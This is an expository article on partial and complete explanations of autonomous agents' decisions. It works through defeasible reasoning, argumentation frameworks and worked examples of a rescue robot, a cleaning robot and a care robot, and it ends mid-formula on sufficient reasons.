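# Partial and complete explanations of an agent's decisions

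## Supporting reasons, opposing reasons and what counts as a complete explanation

An autonomous agent is a computer system that chooses its own actions based on its goals and information. Household robots, satellite schedulers and software assistants can all be agents. When someone asks an agent why it made a decision, it can give a partial explanation, which includes only the reasons for the decision, or a complete explanation, which also includes the reasons against it and shows what defeated them.

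Suppose a household robot brings the washing in from the garden at three in the afternoon, under a blue sky, and its owner asks why. A partial explanation would be that rain was forecast for four o'clock and would soak the clothes. A complete explanation would add that the weather station on the garden shed had reported dry, settled air, which suggested it would not rain. It would also include the robot's reason for relying on the forecast instead, which was that the station's last reading dated from the previous evening and so was poor evidence about the afternoon. Both explanations are true, but the owner learns only from the complete one that the robot's information conflicted and that the station has probably stopped working.

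### Reasons and what defeats them

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) uses "decision" for any output of an AI system, from sorting a picture into a category to selecting an action. An agent's decision is usually a choice of action or goal. A supporting reason counts in favour of the decision the agent made. An opposing reason counts against it or in favour of an alternative. The forecast supported bringing the washing in, and the station's reading opposed it. The age of the reading was a defeater, a reason that removes the force of another reason.

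Philosophers developed the theory of defeaters to describe everyday reasoning. Much of that reasoning is defeasible, meaning that the premises make the conclusion reasonable without guaranteeing it. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock describes someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. A single black swan in Australia overturns the conclusion, even though it is still true that the earlier swans were white. In a deductive argument, nobody can rationally give up the conclusion while keeping every premise.

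Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeater, and the swan example illustrates both. Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white. His report is a rebutting defeater, a reason to deny the conclusion that all swans are white. Then Simon, whom everyone trusts, warns that Herbert is incompetent. This warning is an undercutting defeater because it breaks the link between Herbert's saying something and its being true. It isn't evidence that all swans are white, and it doesn't dispute that Herbert made the report. In the garden example, the station's reading rebuts the prediction of rain, and the reading's age undercuts that rebuttal. Designers of argument-based agents often use "undercut" for an argument that denies a premise, for example, that the robot misread the display and the station never reported dry air. In both senses, undercutting removes a reason's force without showing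 that its conclusion is false.

In simple cases, an argument is accepted if every argument against it is defeated, and defeated if any argument against it is accepted. There is no argument against Simon's warning, so it is accepted. That defeats Herbert's report and restores the original conclusion about swans. The rule gives no answer when two arguments count against each other and nothing else separates them. Pollock imagines a windowless room where Jones comes in and says it is raining, then Smith comes in and says it is not. Both are reliable, and Pollock advises believing neither. A robot deciding whether to bring in the washing cannot simply suspend judgment, because leaving the clothes outside is also a decision. It needs a further rule, such as trusting the source with the better record or risking the less harmful mistake. A complete explanation has to include that rule, because without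 it nobody could see why one side prevailed.

A supporting reason therefore creates only a presumption in favour of a decision. If the forecaster had withdrawn the rain warning at half past two, everything in the partial explanation would still be true, since the morning forecast gave rain for four o'clock and rain soaks clothes. But the robot should then have left the washing where it was.

### Other meanings of "partial" and "complete"

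Researchers also use both words for quite different things, and a finding about one of them need not hold for another.

An explanation can leave facts out and still guarantee the decision. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, describes a program that classifies patients as having a disease or not. It answers yes for Rob, who has diabetes, is underweight and has blood type A. As long as he has diabetes and blood type A, the answer stays yes at any weight. A smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision is called a sufficient reason. The robot's forecast was not a sufficient reason, because a withdrawn warning would have changed the decision. Two explanations can therefore both be partial even though only one guarantees the decision. Borg and Bex (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, apply the same idea to arguments, and look for the smallest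 sets that are necessary or sufficient for accepting a given argument.

Darwiche's term "complete reason" is also confusing. It means the weakest condition, built from the facts of the case, that still guarantees the decision. If there are several sufficient reasons, the complete reason joins them with "or". Rob's diagnosis has only one, so his complete reason is again diabetes together with blood type A. It leaves out his weight and whatever counted against the diagnosis. It is complete because it covers every way the facts of his case guarantee the decision.

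A contrastive explanation is partial because it answers a narrower question. Miller, who surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences, concludes that people ask why something happened instead of something else, which he calls the foil. If the owner asks why the robot fetched the washing at three and not at half past three, the forecast is not part of the answer, because it favours both times equally. The answer might be that the robot had to recharge from half past three, which would explain the choice of time but omit the main reason for fetching the washing at all. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) connects this kind of explanation to logic through necessary reasons. A necessary reason is a minimal set of facts, at least one of which must stay true for the decision to be guaranteed.

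*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) defines partial explanations in terms of causes and probabilities. In one example, Victoria's holiday in the Canary Islands explains her tan only if the sun shone there. If the person asking gives sunshine a probability of 0.9, the holiday is a partial explanation with a "goodness" of 0.9, and adding the sunshine makes it complete. *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (2013) criticises an earlier approach of Pearl's, in which a complete explanation is an entire possible world, with a truth value for every proposition, relevant or not. In argumentation theory, a "complete extension" is a set of arguments that an agent can accept together under a certain rule, not an explanation.

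User studies often use "completeness" to mean how much of a system an explanation covers. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) borrow two terms from logic. Soundness ("nothing but the truth") is how accurately each part of an explanation describes the system, and completeness ("the whole truth") is how much of the system the explanation describes. The fuller name "descriptive completeness" distinguishes this sense from the others. An explanation is less sound if it gives a few simple rules for an agent that actually adds up weighted features, and less descriptively complete if it reveals only some of the agent's reasoning.

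Designers can vary the two independently. The robot's partial explanation was sound in what it included. An explanation with reasons on both sides would be unsound if the robot had made up an opposing reason afterwards to make it look balanced. High descriptive completeness doesn't require opposing reasons either. In their study of a music recommender, Kulesza and colleagues raised completeness by adding, for example, an overview of the algorithm and a larger sample of the listeners whose tastes it had used. A user could read all of this without finding a reason against a song.

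### Complete for which question, and from which record

Whether an explanation is complete depends on the question asked. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) concerns a program that schedules Earth-observation satellites. Operators may want to know why the program accepted an order for an image, why it rejected one, or what would get a rejected order accepted. For a rejection, Khan's method forces the order into the schedule and checks whether any workable schedule remains. If none does, it removes the constraints one at a time, restoring a constraint only if the order would be possible without it. Every constraint that remains is needed to rule out the order, and Khan calls the explanation complete because together they are sufficient to do so.

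Other questions need different information, and a complete answer to one can be useless for another. If a schedule could include the rejected order but would be worth less, the answer is which orders would be displaced and how much value the mission would lose. Explaining why an order was accepted requires comparing it with the orders that might have taken its place and identifying the limits that the schedule has already reached. An operator who wants a rejected order accepted needs to know the least disruptive change to the plan that would allow it.

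On Khan's test schedule, an explanation method built separately from the scheduler missed at least one cause of every rejection that had more than one. An operator who acted on such an incomplete explanation would remove one cause and find the order still rejected. In 29% of cases, the method also named a factor that had not caused the result. These figures come from a single, deliberately varied scheduling problem, so they show that the failures occur but are weak evidence of how common they are elsewhere.

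An explanation is also limited by what the agent has recorded. Khan's scheduler drops imaging opportunities with too much forecast cloud before it builds its optimisation model, so an explanation can mention the cloud only if the program records what it dropped. No agent can report a consideration that it never represented. If the robot did not know about the neighbour's bonfire, it will not give smoke as a reason for or against its decision, but its explanation may still be complete in the sense that it includes everything the robot recorded.

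### Every explanation selects from a longer story

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel calls an explanation partial when it accounts for less than it seems to. His example is a slip of the pen by Sigmund Freud. In September, when he was short of patients, Freud wrote down the October date on which one was due to arrive, and he attributed the slip to a wish that she were already there. Hempel replies that even if slips do express wishes, the wish explains only why Freud made some slip that expressed it, not why he wrote that particular date in that particular place. Similarly, the robot's forecast explains why it protected the washing in some way, but not why it carried the clothes indoors when it could have covered them.

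For Hempel, too, completeness depends on the exact question. If someone heats a copper rod and stretches it at the same time, either the heat or the stretching fully explains why it grew longer, but neither alone explains by how much. Nobody could completely explain a whole event such as the eruption of Vesuvius in 79, because a full description would be endless, covering every temperature in the lava and every victim's fate. People can explain only a fact that they have put into a sentence. How much they need to hear also varies. Hempel mentions a man who could not understand why his house went cold whenever he watched television in winter. It was enough to tell him that the set stood under the thermostat.

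Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, imagines an "ideal text" for each event, containing all the laws, causes and mechanisms behind it. Such a text might be infinitely long, and scientists don't want to write one out. An ordinary explanation removes some uncertainty about what the text contains. Someone who learns that a Geiger counter is clicking because a nearby rock contains uranium learns one central feature of the text and very little of the rest. Explanations therefore lie on a continuum, depending on how much they reveal about the text, and a sensible speaker reveals as much as suits the occasion.

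Railton's ideal text can also include factors that worked against the outcome. He describes a herbicide that cuts a milkweed plant's chance of surviving the next day from 0.9999 to 0.05. One sprayed plant survives anyway. He argues that the spraying belongs in the explanation of its survival, although it made survival far less likely. This is the closest of the older ideas to an opposing reason, but the parallel is loose because the plant survived by chance, whereas an agent acts against an opposing reason because other reasons outweigh it.

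David Lewis holds in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. A car crash may be caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, each of which has its own causes. People who argue about "the" cause disagree only about which part of the history matters for their purposes. The "whole explanation" would be the whole truth about that history, and Lewis thought it very unlikely that anyone could ever know or convey so much. He also counts information about what the history lacks as explanatory. For example, learning that a CIA man was present purely by coincidence at a statesman's sudden death tells us that there was no plot.

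An artificial agent's decision is easier to explain in one respect, because the designer can fix where the explanation stops. A complete explanation of the washing covers the reasons on the robot's record and how they defeated one another, but it need not cover why the forecasters expected rain. Designers still shorten explanations within those limits. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) builds explanations from desires, beliefs and preferences for agents that act on stored beliefs, desires and intentions. Its method omits the general desire for coffee when the explanation already contains the desire for office coffee, because the narrower desire is more informative.

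### What users want explanations for

A user may want to understand a decision, decide whether to trust the agent, or catch its errors. Miller reports a working hypothesis in the field that users of more transparent systems will understand them better and therefore trust them. Kulesza and colleagues point out that users need some understanding of an agent before they can correct it. Khan's concern is that operators who aren't given reasons cannot check a schedule against the mission's priorities. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) makes arguments on both sides a requirement for trustworthy AI.

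The three aims can require different explanations. The forecast alone may be enough for the owner to understand why the washing line is empty. To decide whether to trust the robot, the owner has to know how it handles conflicting information, and may rightly end up trusting it less. Catching errors is harder still. The station on the shed may have been working with only its clock wrong, in which case the robot discarded good evidence. The owner could discover this from an explanation that mentions the station, but would have no reason to check after hearing only about the forecast.

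## How an agent builds each explanation from its own arguments

An agent can give a complete explanation only if it has kept the reasons it rejected. *Argumentation-Based Agents that Explain Their Decisions* (Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and Tacla, 2020) describes an agent that keeps them, and defines partial and complete explanations as two ways of reading its records. The paper's example is a robot that searches a disaster area for injured people, takes the severely injured to hospital and sends everyone else to a shelter. At the end of the day, someone asks why it took a 32-year-old man with a broken arm to the hospital instead of sending him to the shelter.

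### The four stages a goal passes

Many designers build agents on the beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) model. A desire is something the agent would like to bring about, and an intention is a desire it has committed itself to. With only these two stages, an agent can report little about how a desire became an intention. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues therefore use a more detailed model, which Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri proposed in 2007. It treats desires and intentions as goals at different points in a four-stage process. Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and colleagues (2019), in *Argumentation-based intention formation process*, had already put this model into a form that a computer can run, using the same rescue robot.

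In the first stage, activation, a belief gives the robot a reason to adopt a goal. If it believes that someone is seriously wounded, the goal of taking that person to hospital becomes active. In the second stage, evaluation, the robot checks for obstacles. If it can carry at most 80 kg and the person weighs 90 kg, it drops the goal. If it finds no obstacle, the goal becomes pursuable.

The third stage, deliberation, deals with conflicting goals. In the 2019 example, the robot has 85 units of energy. The hospital trip needs 65 and answering a call for help in another zone needs 30, so the robot can do either but not both. It keeps the hospital trip, which has an importance of 0.9 against 0.7 for the call, and that goal becomes chosen. In the last stage, checking, the robot confirms that it has a plan for the goal and that the plan's conditions hold. The goal then becomes executive, and the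 robot acts on it.

A goal passes evaluation unless the robot accepts an argument against it. To pass any of the other stages (activation, deliberation and checking), the goal needs at least one accepted argument in its favour.

### Arguments, attacks and extensions

The robot reasons from facts and rules. Strict rules have no exceptions, but defeasible rules can. For example, the robot has a strict rule that an open fracture is a severe injury and a defeasible rule that a fractured bone is a severe injury. An argument is a pair ⟨T, φ⟩, where φ is the conclusion and T is the series of steps leading to it. Each step is a fact or follows from earlier steps by a rule. The steps must be consistent, and none may be unnecessary.

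Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues call arguments about the world, such as how badly the man is hurt, epistemic arguments. Stage arguments conclude whether a goal should move to its next stage. An epistemic argument can rebut another epistemic argument, and it can undercut either kind by contradicting a premise. The formal definition mentions only premises that are facts, but the worked example also counts attacks on intermediate conclusions. Stage arguments attack nothing, so the arguments for the hospital and the shelter don't attack each other, and the robot decides between them by settling how severe the injury is.

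An argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with a list of which attacks which. The robot builds one for each stage and then has to work out which arguments it can accept together. It uses definitions that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another.
- A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
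- A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
- A preferred extension is a complete extension that no larger one contains. The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

The rescue robot uses preferred extensions because they accept as much as possible, but there can be several. When there are, the 2019 version of the robot picks the one with the most arguments for the disputed belief or, if there is a tie, the one that allows the most goals.

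### The man with the broken arm

The robot has three facts about the man. He has a fractured bone, the fracture is in his arm, and it is an open fracture. The robot uses these facts and its rules to build the eight arguments below, which bear on whether to activate the hospital goal.

| Argument | Content | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | He has a fractured bone. | Yes |
| B | The fracture is in his arm. | Yes |
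| C | It is an open fracture. | Yes |
| D | A fractured bone is normally a severe injury, so he is severely injured. | Yes |
| E | A fractured arm is normally not a severe injury, so he is not severely injured. | No |
| F | An open fracture is always a severe injury, so he is severely injured. | Yes |
| G | His fractured bone makes him severely injured, so take him to hospital. | Yes |
| H | His open fracture makes him severely injured, so take him to hospital. | Yes |

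There are four attacks. D and E attack each other because they reach opposite conclusions. F attacks E for the same reason. E attacks G because G depends on the injury being severe.

Nothing attacks A, B, C, F or H, so the robot accepts them. F attacks E, and nothing defends E, so the robot rejects E. E was the only argument attacking D and G, so the robot accepts them too. The seven accepted arguments, {A, B, C, D, F, G, H}, form the only complete extension of this framework, which is therefore also the preferred, grounded and stable extension. Since it contains an argument for going to the hospital, that goal becomes active.

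Without C, the open fracture, there would be no F or H. D and E would then attack each other, and no other argument would favor either one. The robot would have one preferred extension for the hospital and another for the shelter.

The robot stores these eight arguments and four attacks for the hospital goal. The 2020 paper also prints a framework for the whole activation stage, with eight attacks. Of the four extra attacks, two concern the shelter, and the other two are by E on F and H. E can then defend itself against all its attackers, and there is a second preferred extension in which the man goes to the shelter. The paper reports only the first. The rule behind F is strict, which would be a good reason to ignore an attack on F from a defeasible argument, but the paper's definition of rebuttal makes no such exception.

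Under the 2019 rule for choosing between extensions, the robot would still take the man to hospital, since two arguments support the injury being severe and only one supports it being minor. But the robot would be choosing by counting arguments, and the stored frameworks cannot record the counting rule. The same problem occurs at the evaluation stage, where the robot has conflicting reports about a hospital bed.

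### What the goal memory keeps

After each stage, the robot adds a record to the memory of every goal it considered. The record contains the status that the goal reached or failed to reach, such as "active" or "not active", and a sub-framework, which is the part of the stage's framework that concerns this goal. The sub-framework contains the stage arguments for the goal, the epistemic arguments that attack them, the arguments that attack those, and all the attacks among them. In the example, the robot also keeps simple arguments, such as A, B and C, that the others depend on.

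If a goal g has n records, R₁ is the sub-framework in the first record and X₁ is the extension that the robot selected from it, and so on up to Rₙ and Xₙ, then

complete explanation of g = R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ

partial explanation of g = X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

The complete explanation combines everything in the records, including the attacks. The partial explanation combines only the accepted arguments. It contains no attacks because an extension is a set of arguments.

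The partial explanation for the activation of the hospital goal is the set of seven arguments. In words, the man had a fractured bone, the fracture was in his arm and it was open, so he was severely injured and the robot took him to hospital. The complete explanation adds E and the four attacks, so the robot also reports that a broken arm might not have counted as severe, but that it judged this injury severe because open fractures always are.

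The partial explanation still includes B, the fact that the fracture was in the man's arm, even though B is not a reason to go to hospital. B supports only the conclusion that the injury was minor, which the robot rejected. It is included because nothing attacks it, and an extension collects what the robot accepts, whether or not it favours the decision. Someone who hears about the arm alongside the open fracture could easily take both for reasons to go to hospital. To list just the supporting reasons, a designer would have to trace back from G and H and keep only what they depend on, which would remove B.

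If the definitions are read literally, they combine the records of all four stages. The complete explanation of the hospital goal would then have sixteen arguments and seven attacks, and the partial one would have thirteen arguments. The paper's printed answers use only the record of the activation stage, and Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues allow the robot to use whichever part of its memory suits the question.

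They consider the complete explanation more accurate, but they base this on the rescue example alone and ran no user study. They open the paper with the hope that agents able to explain themselves would be better understood, more reliable and more widely accepted, but they give no evidence for any of the three. In a later version, *Goal Reasoning and Explanations Generation in BDI-extended Agents*, Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues rebuild the model on ASPIC+, a general framework for building arguments from rules. They evaluate it with proofs and a simulator called ArgAgent, and again report no user study.

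### Why not the shelter?

The robot had one argument, S, for sending the man to the shelter, which was that he is not severely injured because his fracture is in his arm. D and F both attack S because they imply that the injury is severe. The shelter goal's memory therefore has a single record, "not active", with seven arguments (A to F and S) and five attacks. The robot accepts A, B, C, D and F, and rejects E and S.

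By the definition, those five accepted arguments are the partial explanation of why the man did not go to the shelter. They establish that he was severely injured, but they don't mention the shelter. The rule that the shelter is for people with minor injuries appears only in S, which was not accepted, so someone who doesn't know the rule cannot connect the answer to the question. The partial answer printed in the paper includes S anyway, contrary to the paper's definition. The wording that follows still leaves out the shelter, and Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues concede that it does not fully explain the decision.

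Any goal that fails at activation has this problem. It fails because the robot accepts no argument for it, so the accepted set cannot contain one. A partial explanation can answer a "why not" question about a goal that fails at evaluation. If the man had weighed 90 kg, the robot would have accepted the argument that he was too heavy to carry, and a partial explanation of why he did not go to hospital would have included it.

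The complete explanation of the hospital goal also has a gap. The user asked why the robot chose the hospital instead of the shelter, but this explanation contains no argument about the shelter. It includes E, that the injury was minor, but not S, which belongs to the shelter goal's memory. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues note that the answer covers "only half the question". To cover the other half, the robot adds the complete explanation of the shelter goal. The two explanations together contain nine arguments and six attacks, and most of the second explanation repeats the first.

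Joining two memories is a clumsy way to answer a contrastive question. In *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, Borg and Bex (2022) instead ask why an agent can accept one argument but not another, the foil, and work out when an explanation of that contrast is meaningful. Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla (2023) began to do the same for the four-stage model in *Towards Generating P-Contrastive Explanations for Goal Selection in Extended-BDI Agents*. Their method stops at selecting the beliefs that a contrastive explanation would use.

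A more serious gap concerns the call for help from another zone, a goal that became active and pursuable but that the robot did not choose. A goal fails at deliberation when it has no supporting argument, even if nothing attacks it, so the deliberation record for this goal contains an empty framework. If someone asks why the robot did not answer the call, the partial and complete explanations are identical. Both contain only reasons for going, namely the call and the argument that the robot should go where people ask for help.

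The actual reason for the agent's decision lies in the calculations that precede the argument. In the 2019 example, the robot compares the energy its plans need and the importance of its goals, then stores only the belief that the hospital trip is the most valuable. The comparison never becomes an argument, so the "complete" explanation omits it.

### Recording why a goal lost

Morveli-Espinoza, Tacla and Jasinski (2020) deal with this stage separately in *An Argumentation-Based Approach for Explaining Goal Selection in Intelligent Agents*. Their example is a floor-cleaning robot with 90 units of battery. It has found dirt, which it could pick up or mop. It has also detected a fault in itself, and could go to a workshop for repairs or wait for a mechanic. Picking up the dirt would take 70 units, mopping 60 and the trip to the workshop 30.

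The robot records the kind of conflict between two goals. Cleaning conflicts with going to the workshop because the plans contradict each other. Picking up the dirt and going to the workshop would also use too much battery. Picking up the dirt conflicts with mopping because doing both would be redundant. The robot chooses the conflict-free set of goals with the highest total preference, which is to mop the floor and have the mechanic come.

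The agent then builds a new framework for each goal, with arguments for and against pursuing it. Suppose someone asks the robot why it did not pick up the dirt. Its preference values are 0.75 for picking up, 0.8 for mopping and 0.6 for going to the workshop. The paper's rules give one argument for picking up, which is that it conflicts with going to the workshop and the robot prefers picking up. The first argument against is that picking up is redundant alongside mopping, which the robot prefers, and the second is that picking up is not in the set of goals with the highest total preference. Only arguments about total preference can defeat others, so the second argument against picking up defeats the argument for it.

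Here the accepted arguments include those against the goal, so the robot can answer a "why not" question without using the arguments it rejected. The shelter example had no arguments against the goal, because at activation the robot can argue only for a goal.

These arguments are still formulas. In *Generating Pseudo-Natural Language Explanations for Goal Selection*, Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla turn them into sentences by attaching a template to each rule and filling in the names of the goals and the type of conflict from the argument. When a user asks the simulated robot why it mopped one spot, it replies that mopping there conflicted with picking up dirt elsewhere because of limited resources, and that it preferred to mop. It adds that mopping belonged to the set of goals with the highest utility.

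### Lean and argumentative explanations

*Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations* (Fan and Toni, 2022) also defines a short and a long explanation, but for choices among options that meet different goals. In its example, someone wants accommodation in London that is cheap and near. Imperial College Halls are both, the John Howard Hotel is near but not cheap, and the Ritz is neither. The halls are "strongly dominant" because they meet every goal.

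The lean explanation for choosing the halls is the set of goals they meet, {cheap, near}. Fan and Toni intend it for people who don't need to know how the system chooses. The argumentative explanation presents the reasoning as a dispute between an imaginary proponent and opponent. The proponent puts forward the halls. The opponent objects that the halls are not strongly dominant unless they are cheap, and the proponent replies that they are. The opponent makes the same objection about being near, the proponent replies that they are near, and the opponent has no further objections.

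Formally, the dispute is a tree with the proponent's claim at the root, and each argument below it attacks the one above. The claim succeeds if the proponent can answer every objection without relying on anything that its own answers attack. Fan and Toni explain a successful option with a tree whose final arguments rest on as few assumptions as possible, and a failed option with a tree that leaves as few objections as possible unanswered.

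Fan and Toni prove that the lean explanation can be obtained directly from the tree. For the halls, it consists of the goals in the proponent's final replies. The hotel is not strongly dominant because the proponent has no answer to the objection about price, and the lean explanation for this failure is {cheap}. Lean explanations can answer "why not" questions because Fan and Toni define them for failure as well as success.

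Whether a lean explanation is partial depends on the test the option had to pass. If the halls are unavailable, the hotel is the best choice because it meets every goal that any remaining option meets. Its lean explanation lists "near" as met and "cheap" as unmet, so it includes the hotel's drawback.

In another version, all three places are clean, only the hotel is near and only the halls are cheap. The hotel and the halls each meet a goal that the other doesn't, so both pass a weaker test, which requires that no other place meets all the same goals and more. The lean explanation for the halls is that they are clean and, unlike the hotel, cheap. It leaves out that the hotel is near. In the argumentative explanation, the opponent raises this advantage and the proponent answers that the halls are cheap. The lean and argumentative explanations here correspond closely to a partial and a complete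 explanation.

They correspond less well in the first example, where the opponent's objections are only assumptions, such as that the halls are not cheap. The system's own data refute them at once. The rescue robot's argument that the injury was minor, by contrast, rested on a true fact about the man. An argumentative explanation can therefore be long and full of objections even when no real reason counted against the decision.

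### A care robot that scores its duties

In *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) apply argumentation to a robot that looks after an elderly patient. In one situation, it is time for the patient's medication, the robot has given a reminder, the patient has refused, and the robot's battery is full. The robot can charge, remind the patient again, try to engage the patient, warn that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or go and wait for another task.

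It scores each action on seven duties, using positive numbers for duties the action satisfies and negative numbers for those it violates. Warning the patient scores 1 for minimising harm, −1 for doing the patient good and −1 for respecting autonomy. Charging scores 1 for staying ready, −1 for minimising harm and −1 for doing good. A program has learned how much better one action must score than another to be preferable, based on ethicists' judgments about pairs of actions.

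The argument for each action rests on the assumption that the action's scores are acceptable. If another action is preferable, the robot uses that action's scores to build an argument that attacks this assumption. This situation has ten arguments and a single extension, which contains the argument for warning the patient and one argument against each of charging, notifying and waiting for a task.

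Liao and colleagues explain a rejected action by naming an accepted argument that attacks it, along with that argument's premises. The robot rejects charging because warning scores two points higher on minimising harm, and the relevant clause of the learned principle requires a lead of only one. Like a complete explanation, this one contains the losing argument and the argument that defeats it. It leaves out two other arguments against charging, based on notifying the overseer and on waiting for a task, because the robot rejected those as well.

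The robot explains its decision to warn by saying that nothing attacks the argument for warning. No opposing reason appears as an argument, although warning infringes the patient's autonomy and violates the duty to do good. These violations appear only as negative numbers inside the argument's premise. Liao and colleagues write in their commentary that reducing harm overrides both. Had they made each duty a separate argument, the violations would have appeared in the framework as reasons against the warning. How much a complete explanation contains thus depends partly on what the designer treats as an argument.

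The robot can also argue about its perceptions. In a second situation, its sensors indicate that the battery is both low and fully charged. A low battery cannot be full, and a full battery that is working normally is not low. The robot also knows that the battery is abnormal, so it rejects the reading that the battery is full. The explanation can include the rejected reading and what defeated it, much as in the broken arm example.

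In the first situation, the robot builds no argument for reminding the patient again or for trying to engage the patient, because neither action satisfies any of the duties. If a relative asks why it did not give another reminder, the robot has no rejected argument to explain. It would have to look outside its arguments to the scores, which show that another reminder would violate four duties and satisfy none.

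## What a user can infer from each explanation

A user who knows only that the rescue robot took a man to hospital cannot tell how the robot reached that decision. There may have been no uncertainty, or the robot may have received conflicting reports and used some rule to resolve the conflict. An explanation informs the user by ruling out some of these possibilities.

To put this exactly, let W be the set of internal states that the user thinks possible, and let e(s) be the explanation that the agent gives in state s. After hearing explanation x, the user is left with the states

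{s ∈ W : e(s) = x}

and the informational content of x is the set of all the other states in W. This measure assumes that the agent reports its records truthfully and that the user knows how it turns records into explanations. Length does not count. A long explanation that leaves open the same states as a short one is no more informative.

### A tie over a hospital bed

Once the goal of taking the man with the broken arm to hospital is active, the robot looks for obstacles. It believes that the hospital has no bed for him. It also believes that new beds have arrived, and a defeasible rule allows it to conclude that whatever has newly arrived is available. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues build three arguments from these beliefs, not counting the bare fact that the beds arrived.

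| Argument | Content |
|---|---|
| J | No bed is available. |
| K | New beds have arrived, so a bed is available. |
| L | No bed is available, so the robot cannot take him to hospital. |

J and K attack each other, and K also attacks L by contradicting its premise. The two preferred extensions are {K} and {J, L}. The robot selects {K} because {J, L} would stop the goal from proceeding.

The partial explanation of this stage is therefore K alone, the argument that a bed was available because new beds had arrived. The explanation would have been the same if the robot had treated the delivery as better evidence, so that K attacked J but J did not attack K. In that case, {K} would have been the only preferred extension. A hospital coordinator who hears the explanation cannot tell whether K and J attacked each other or only K attacked J.

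The table lists four states that all end with the man in hospital.

| State of the robot | Partial explanation | Complete explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing suggested that beds were lacking | Empty | Empty |
| K defeated J outright | K | J, K and L, with K attacking J and L |
| J and K tied, and the robot favoured the goal | K | J, K and L, with J and K attacking each other and K attacking L |
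| J and K tied, and the robot trusted the delivery record | K | The same as for the other tie |

The partial explanation leaves three of these states open, and the complete explanation leaves two. The partial explanation excludes the state with no doubt about beds only because, at this stage, the robot stores no arguments about a goal unless at least one of them opposes it. A user who knew this could infer from the presence of K that at least one argument opposed the trip, but most users would take K for an ordinary supporting reason.

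The complete explanation shows the tie but not the rule that broke it, because the robot's memory does not record that rule. The coordinator has reason to care which rule it was. If the robot settles every such tie in favour of its goal, it will disregard any obstacle on which its information conflicts and will eventually drive patients to full hospitals. If it instead gives too much weight to delivery records, the fault is narrower and better records would fix it.

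*Choices and their consequences* (Baumann and Ulbricht, 2021) shows how to locate such ties by splitting an extension into free choices and their consequences. The choices arise on even cycles, which are loops of attacks through an even number of arguments, such as the loop between J and K. The rest of the extension follows by repeatedly adding the arguments that the accepted ones defend. Baumann and Ulbricht suggest that the choice itself can serve as the explanation. For the bed, the explanation would be that the robot chose K over J. The coordinator would then know where the arguments stopped determining the outcome, but the designer would still have to record why the robot chose K.

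### Checking, predicting and contesting a decision

A user can check from a partial explanation whether the conclusion follows from the arguments the robot accepted. Here, the robot accepted that open fractures are always severe, that severe injuries call for a hospital, and that the man had an open fracture. The user cannot check whether the robot should have accepted those arguments, since that depends on attacks the partial explanation omits. The complete explanation lets the user repeat the calculation. Doing so confirms the robot's answer about the severity of the injury, because the stored arguments have only one complete extension. For the bed, the user finds two preferred extensions and learns that the arguments alone did not determine the answer.

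Predicting a reversal is harder, and a partial explanation can mislead the user. The partial explanation of the man's case includes the argument that a fractured bone is normally a severe injury. This argument would still apply if the fracture had not been open, so the user would expect the man to go to hospital anyway. The complete explanation also includes the argument that a fractured arm is normally not severe. It lets the user see that, without the open fracture, the two arguments would have tied and the man might have gone to the shelter. Similarly, in the bed example, only a user who knows about J and L can predict that the robot would have left the man behind if the delivery had turned out to be a clerical error.

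Even a user who can see every argument can draw the wrong lesson from asking what the robot would have done without a piece of evidence. Suppose the robot drives to the hospital on a road that someone has reported as blocked. Live pictures show that the road is open. A traffic report updated that morning also shows it as open, but the robot sets the report aside because live pictures supersede it. Without the pictures, the robot would still have taken the road, because it would have relied on the traffic report instead. The user may then conclude that the pictures played no part in the decision, although the robot relied on them.

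Liu, Shao and Liao (2026) analyse an abstract example with this structure in *Beyond But-for Test*. They write an equation for each argument, under which the argument is accepted if all its attackers are rejected, rejected if at least one attacker is accepted, and undecided otherwise. To find what the decision rested on, they change the status of one argument while holding selected others at their actual status. In the road example, they would remove the pictures and keep the traffic report rejected. The report of a blocked road is then accepted and the robot does not take the road, so the pictures count as a cause. A user who wants to predict the robot's behaviour should let the traffic report take over when the pictures are removed, but a user who wants to know why it drove this way should keep the traffic report rejected.

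Users can dispute only the reasons an explanation gives them. A coordinator who is given K alone can dispute the delivery. One who is also given J might reply that J should have outweighed K, because the ward reported after the delivery that it had no bed. The coordinator might also object that the robot's design gives a general presumption about deliveries the same weight as a direct report about beds.

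When a goal is rejected, a partial explanation can identify an accepted obstacle that stopped it, although it did not help with the shelter. Even when it identifies an obstacle, it can hide a tie. If the robot had selected {J, L}, it could have answered that it could not take the man to hospital because no bed was available. That answer fits the question and is easy to follow, but the coordinator would not learn from it that new beds had arrived.

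### Facts that guarantee a decision

Some explanations rule out possibilities of another sort. They concern how the system would have treated other cases. The theory behind them treats a decision-maker as a function f that takes a list of facts x and returns a decision f(x). A set S of those facts is sufficient if

f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for every z

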